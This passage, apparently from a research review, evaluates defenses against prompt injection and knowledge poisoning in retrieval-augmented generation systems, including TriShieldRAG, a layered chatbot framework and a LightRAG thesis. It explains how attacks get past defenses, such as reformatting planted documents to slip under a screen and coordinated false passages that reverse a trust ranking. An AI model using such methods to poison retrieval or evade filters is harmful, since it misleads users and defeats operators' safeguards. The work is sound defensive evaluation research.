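| Defense | Whole instruction | Fragmented injection | False claim | Split-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sources | Stops outsiders, not insiders with a key (argued) | Same (argued) | Same (measured in simulation) | Same, if the attack needs a planted passage (argued) |
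| Removal of hidden text | Works on hidden text only (measured) | Works on hidden pieces only (argued) | No effect on visible claims (argued) | No effect on visible passages (argued) |
| Detector on single chunks | Can catch most, with false alarms (measured) | Misses many pieces (measured on reviews) | Almost no effect (measured) | Almost no effect (argued) |
| Detector on the retrieved set | Can catch most (measured) | Finds adjacent pieces (measured on reviews) | Little effect (argued) | Missed all 27 cases (measured with graph scores) |
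| AV Filter | Large reduction if planted passages are few (measured) | Unclear (argued) | Large reduction if planted passages are few (measured) | Two-passage attack mostly succeeds (measured) |
| Markers and prompt rules | Depends heavily on the model (measured) | May help if the model treats every piece as data (argued) | A warning increased endorsement (measured) | Little effect (argued) |
| Training to rank sources | Large reduction in the best models (measured) | Results vary widely by model (measured on agents) | No instruction to reject (argued) | No instruction to reject (argued) |
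| Isolation and voting | Large reduction if planted passages are few (measured) | Keeps the pieces apart (argued) | From large reduction to none, by dataset and attack (measured) | Reduces it, at a cost to multi-step questions (measured) |
| Limits on actions | Blocks forbidden actions, not wrong answers (argued) | Same (argued) | No effect on the answer (argued) | No effect on the answer (argued) |

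## Layered defenses tested against adaptive attackers

Every defense in the table above leaves some kind of attack uncovered, so operators often combine several. If an attack has to get past all the layers, and each layer misses attacks independently of the others, the combined miss rate is the product of the individual rates. With $m_i$ for the share of attacks that layer $i$ misses,

$$P(\text{all three miss})=m_1m_2m_3$$

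Three layers that each independently miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8%. But more layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer independently blocks 5% of harmless questions, the three together block about 14% ($1-0.95^3$).

Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates the combined miss rate when the layers tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose 80% of attacks are crude and each of three layers misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are careful and each layer misses 80% of those. Each layer misses 20% of attacks overall, so multiplication predicts that all three will miss 0.8% ($0.2^3$). They actually miss about 10%, even if they err independently within each group. An attacker who learns to send only careful attacks gets through 51% of the time ($0.8^3$).

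In product-search tests by Yin and colleagues, the two attacks that did best through the full pipeline, CORE-Reason and a close relative, got past all three off-the-shelf guard models, so stacking the guards would have added little against them. One of the guards, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, did detect the instruction override attack, with an F1 score of 95.6%.

### A chatbot framework tested on fixed attacks

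In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) measured every combination of three layers, so their results can be used to check whether the layers are independent. An input screen examines the user's message. A context layer labels each part of the prompt by source and scans the retrieved chunks for known commands. An output audit checks the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's role.

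The percentages in the table are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each prediction is the undefended success rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that remains with each layer alone.

| Layers | Attack success rate | Predicted if independent | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | | 0.0 |
| Input screen | 44.2 | | 5.1 |
| Context layer | 51.8 | | 1.3 |
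| Output audit | 38.6 | | 6.7 |
| Input and context | 31.5 | 32.1 | 5.8 |
| Input and output | 26.7 | 23.9 | 6.9 |
| Context and output | 22.4 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
| All three | 11.3 | 17.3 | 4.8 |

The full framework did somewhat better than it would have if its defenses worked independently. Ahmed and colleagues make the stronger claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects, but in their results the three separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is 60.1.

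The false-positive rate is also odd, because the full framework blocked fewer harmless queries than the input screen did alone, even though that screen still runs first. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the context layer keeping injections away from the output audit, but harmless queries contain no injections. The difference is less than one query out of 224, so it may be noise.

Ahmed and colleagues leave testing the framework against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense, to future work. They fixed their attacks in advance and trained the input classifier on examples from the same collection. Of the 32 test attacks that got through, 12 used wording that the classifier didn't recognize, and an attacker with repeated attempts would look for such wording. Only 100 of the 284 test attacks were indirect, so the overall success rate of 11.3% isn't the success rate for planted documents.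 Ramakrishnan and Balaji had also tested their three-stage defense only against fixed attacks.

### TriShieldRAG

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, did run both kinds of test on their own defense, and reported that it failed the adaptive one. TriShieldRAG targets knowledge poisoning, not injected instructions. It has three layers:

- A document screen scores each text separately for repetition and for patterns typical of planted text, and blocks any that score 0.5 or more.
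- A trust ranking scores the remaining passages by source, by agreement with the other retrieved passages and by relevance, and drops those below 0.35.
- A panel of three models (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answers from the surviving passages. If fewer than two agree, the system removes the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and takes one more vote.

Mohanty and colleagues reused PoisonedRAG's published false passages, document stores and 100 questions per store, again with five planted and five retrieved passages per question. These are the average attack success rates over three or four runs:

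| Store and attack | No defense | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The adaptive attack changed only the formatting of the planted documents, not the false passages in them. It involved no optimization and did not use the retriever to tune the text.

This was enough because the document screen had provided nearly all of the protection. Every planted text in the fixed attack had scored exactly 0.500, the lowest score the screen blocks, and the whole score came from one surface pattern. Without that pattern, all 500 documents scored below the threshold. The 1% result therefore measured one detector and barely tested the trust ranking and the panel.

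On Natural Questions, the new formatting lowered the attack's success rate without defenses from 79% to 56%, although Mohanty and colleagues write that it has no downside for the attacker. The old pattern had evidently helped the attack in some way.

### How the trust ranking came to favor planted text

The trust ranking assumes that legitimate passages agree with one another and that a planted one stands out. Its score is

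$$\text{trust}=0.45\,(\text{source})+0.35\,(\text{consistency})+0.20\,(\text{relevance})$$

where consistency measures how many of a passage's words also occur in the other retrieved passages. But five texts written to support one false claim share a lot of vocabulary, while legitimate passages by different authors may share little. With invented values for consistency and relevance, the scores could look like this:

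| Passage | Source | Consistency | Relevance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| Planted | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

The source values come from the experiment, which labeled the planted documents as poisoned. A real operator wouldn't have that label. Even with it, when four of the five passages were planted, a planted one ranked first for 32% of the Natural Questions items and 63% of the HotpotQA items.

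Mohanty and colleagues had expected consistency to favor planted text only once that text made up half of the results. They measured the crossover at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, where the legitimate web passages resemble one another more. One planted passage among five retrieved makes up 20% of the results, just below the crossover on Natural Questions.

According to their account, the model panel then made the problem worse. Some of its models would detect the conflict and disagree, which triggered the second search. The system first removed the least trusted passages, which now included the legitimate one, and the panel voted again on mostly false evidence. Each layer worked as designed, but the panel relied on a ranking that the attack had already reversed.

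A separate test, in which they set the number of planted passages directly, only partly supports this explanation:

| Planted passages out of five | False answers | Average panel agreement | Questions where the second search removed a legitimate passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

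The second search removed legitimate passages most often when there was no attack, apparently because the models had phrased the same fact differently. It removed no legitimate passages when there were three or four planted ones, where the reversed ranking should have done the most damage. Some of the harm may come from using a panel, since the undefended system used a single model. Mohanty and colleagues saw the two smaller models outvote Claude on several questions it had answered correctly.

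The last row of the table also shows why using models from three companies didn't make the votes independent. All three read the same passages, so when every passage was false they agreed almost unanimously on the false answer. RobustRAG avoids this by answering from each passage separately, and Mohanty and colleagues now consider that design sounder.

The evidence that TriShieldRAG gave no protection is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. It did worse than no defense on Natural Questions but not on HotpotQA. The standard deviations are small, but they come from rerunning the same 100 questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with different questions.

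### A filter that the adaptive attacks never reached

A layered defense for a knowledge base of building regulations seems to give the opposite result. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves text chunks and builds a graph of the entities and relations they mention. The knowledge base contained official UK guidance, and the planted documents gave wrong values for requirements such as the width of an escape stair.

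He combined three layers of defense. A document filter ranks chunks partly by whether their file is on a list of approved documents and its hash matches the listed one. A graph check removes relations that contradict a table of official values. A citation check uses a small model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence, and withholds the answer if it doesn't.

He also built an adaptive attack against each layer. With all three layers active, none of these attacks got a chunk from a planted document into the model's context. But the attacks were weak even without a defense, succeeding 12.0%, 0.5% and 8.8% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the ordinary attack they were meant to improve on. The weakest, aimed at the graph check, produced planted text for only 32 of the 72 target questions.

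The document filter ranked every chunk from an unlisted file below the cutoff, so it did not have to recognize any of this text as false. The attack aimed at the filter made its text more relevant and less unusual, but its documents were still not on the list. He concludes that the adaptive test "had nothing to read". When he left only the citation check on, the attack designed for that check still showed no detectable advantage.

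TriShieldRAG screened documents by their wording, which the attacker writes, while He's filter checked whether the operator had approved the file. TriShieldRAG also used information about sources, but only as one part of a score, where other signals could outweigh it. An approved list suits a store of official regulations, but neither it nor RAGShield's signatures suit a queue of tickets from outsiders.

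Filtering out the planted chunks didn't remove all of their content from the prompt. With only the document filter active, 5 of 216 answers still gave the attacker's value without citing a planted chunk. LightRAG also adds descriptions of entities and relations to the prompt, and it had generated some of these from the planted documents. In a later run, He inspected six complete prompts for two such questions and found the false claim in the graph descriptions in all six. None of the three layers checked those descriptions.

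He's full comparison also shows how an extra layer can make a system worse. The table gives percentages for the 72 questions under the ordinary attack, each asked three times.

| Layers | Attack success rate | Refused | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0 | 42 |
| Document filter | 2.3 | 0 | 86 |
| Graph check | 16.7 | 0 | 45 |
| Citation check | 4.6 | 72 | 5 |
| Document filter and citation check | 0.0 | 77 | 19 |
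| All three | 0.0 | 80 | 17 |

The full defense had the lowest attack success rate, but the system answered five times as many questions correctly with the document filter alone. The citation check alone reduced accuracy on unattacked questions from 90% to 15%.

### What a credible evaluation reports

An evaluation should start with the planted document outside the index and follow it through chunking, retrieval, reranking and the answer. Even the speed setting of an approximate index can matter, since the fastest one Mohanty and colleagues tried missed 28% of the passages that an exact search would return. If a search misses 28% of the legitimate passages, a planted text that would have been one of five makes up about 26% of the evidence instead of 20%, which is past the point where the trust ranking reversed on Natural Questions.

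The test questions should be real users' questions in their own words, and at least some should be unknown to the attacker. TriShieldRAG's planted texts were written for the exact 100 questions in its test.

An adaptive test needs two checks. First, the adapted attack should work about as well as the original when the defense is off. The attacks tested by He failed this check. Second, the adapted attack should be shown to get past the layer it targets. Mohanty and colleagues enforced this by stopping a run unless every planted document passed the document screen. Any report of the test should also state what the attacker knew and how many attempts were allowed. Chang and colleagues set a useful example by testing each of their retrieval defenses against both an unaware attacker and an informed one.

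This standard comes from earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Mohanty and colleagues recount that Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses accepted at one conference relied on an effect that tailored attacks could overcome. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defenses.

Some defenses have reportedly survived adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to revise attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter looks for a known secret, and a false answer usually contains nothing comparable to look for. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen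 (2026) rank text by its relevance to the question instead of trying to detect attacks. They report that, of the methods compared, only theirs stayed usable against a fully adaptive attacker. Like a reranker, however, it has no obvious way to detect a false claim that is relevant to the question.

The attack set should include instructions split across chunks, and the results should report the share of trials in which every piece reaches the prompt. None of the three layered studies tested split instructions. The set should also include distributed false claims. Zhang and colleagues tested the InceptionRAG attack against RAGForensics, a defense that uses a language model to trace bad answers to planted texts, and the attack succeeded more than 48% of the time on every dataset.

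An evaluation should report correct answers, false answers and refusals separately for each configuration, with and without an attack. A detector also needs a false-positive rate measured on a realistic mix of documents. Yin and colleagues tested their guards on equal numbers of clean and attacked listings, and again with about nine clean listings for each attacked one. Real stores probably have a far smaller share of attacked listings than either test.

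Each rate needs a confidence interval based on the number of different questions, because repeated runs of the same question are not independent. One success in 100 questions, as in TriShieldRAG's best result, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. For the adaptive attack on Natural Questions, the 95% intervals are roughly 46% to 65% without the defense and 52% to 71% with it. Since both systems answered the same questions, a paired comparison would be more precise.
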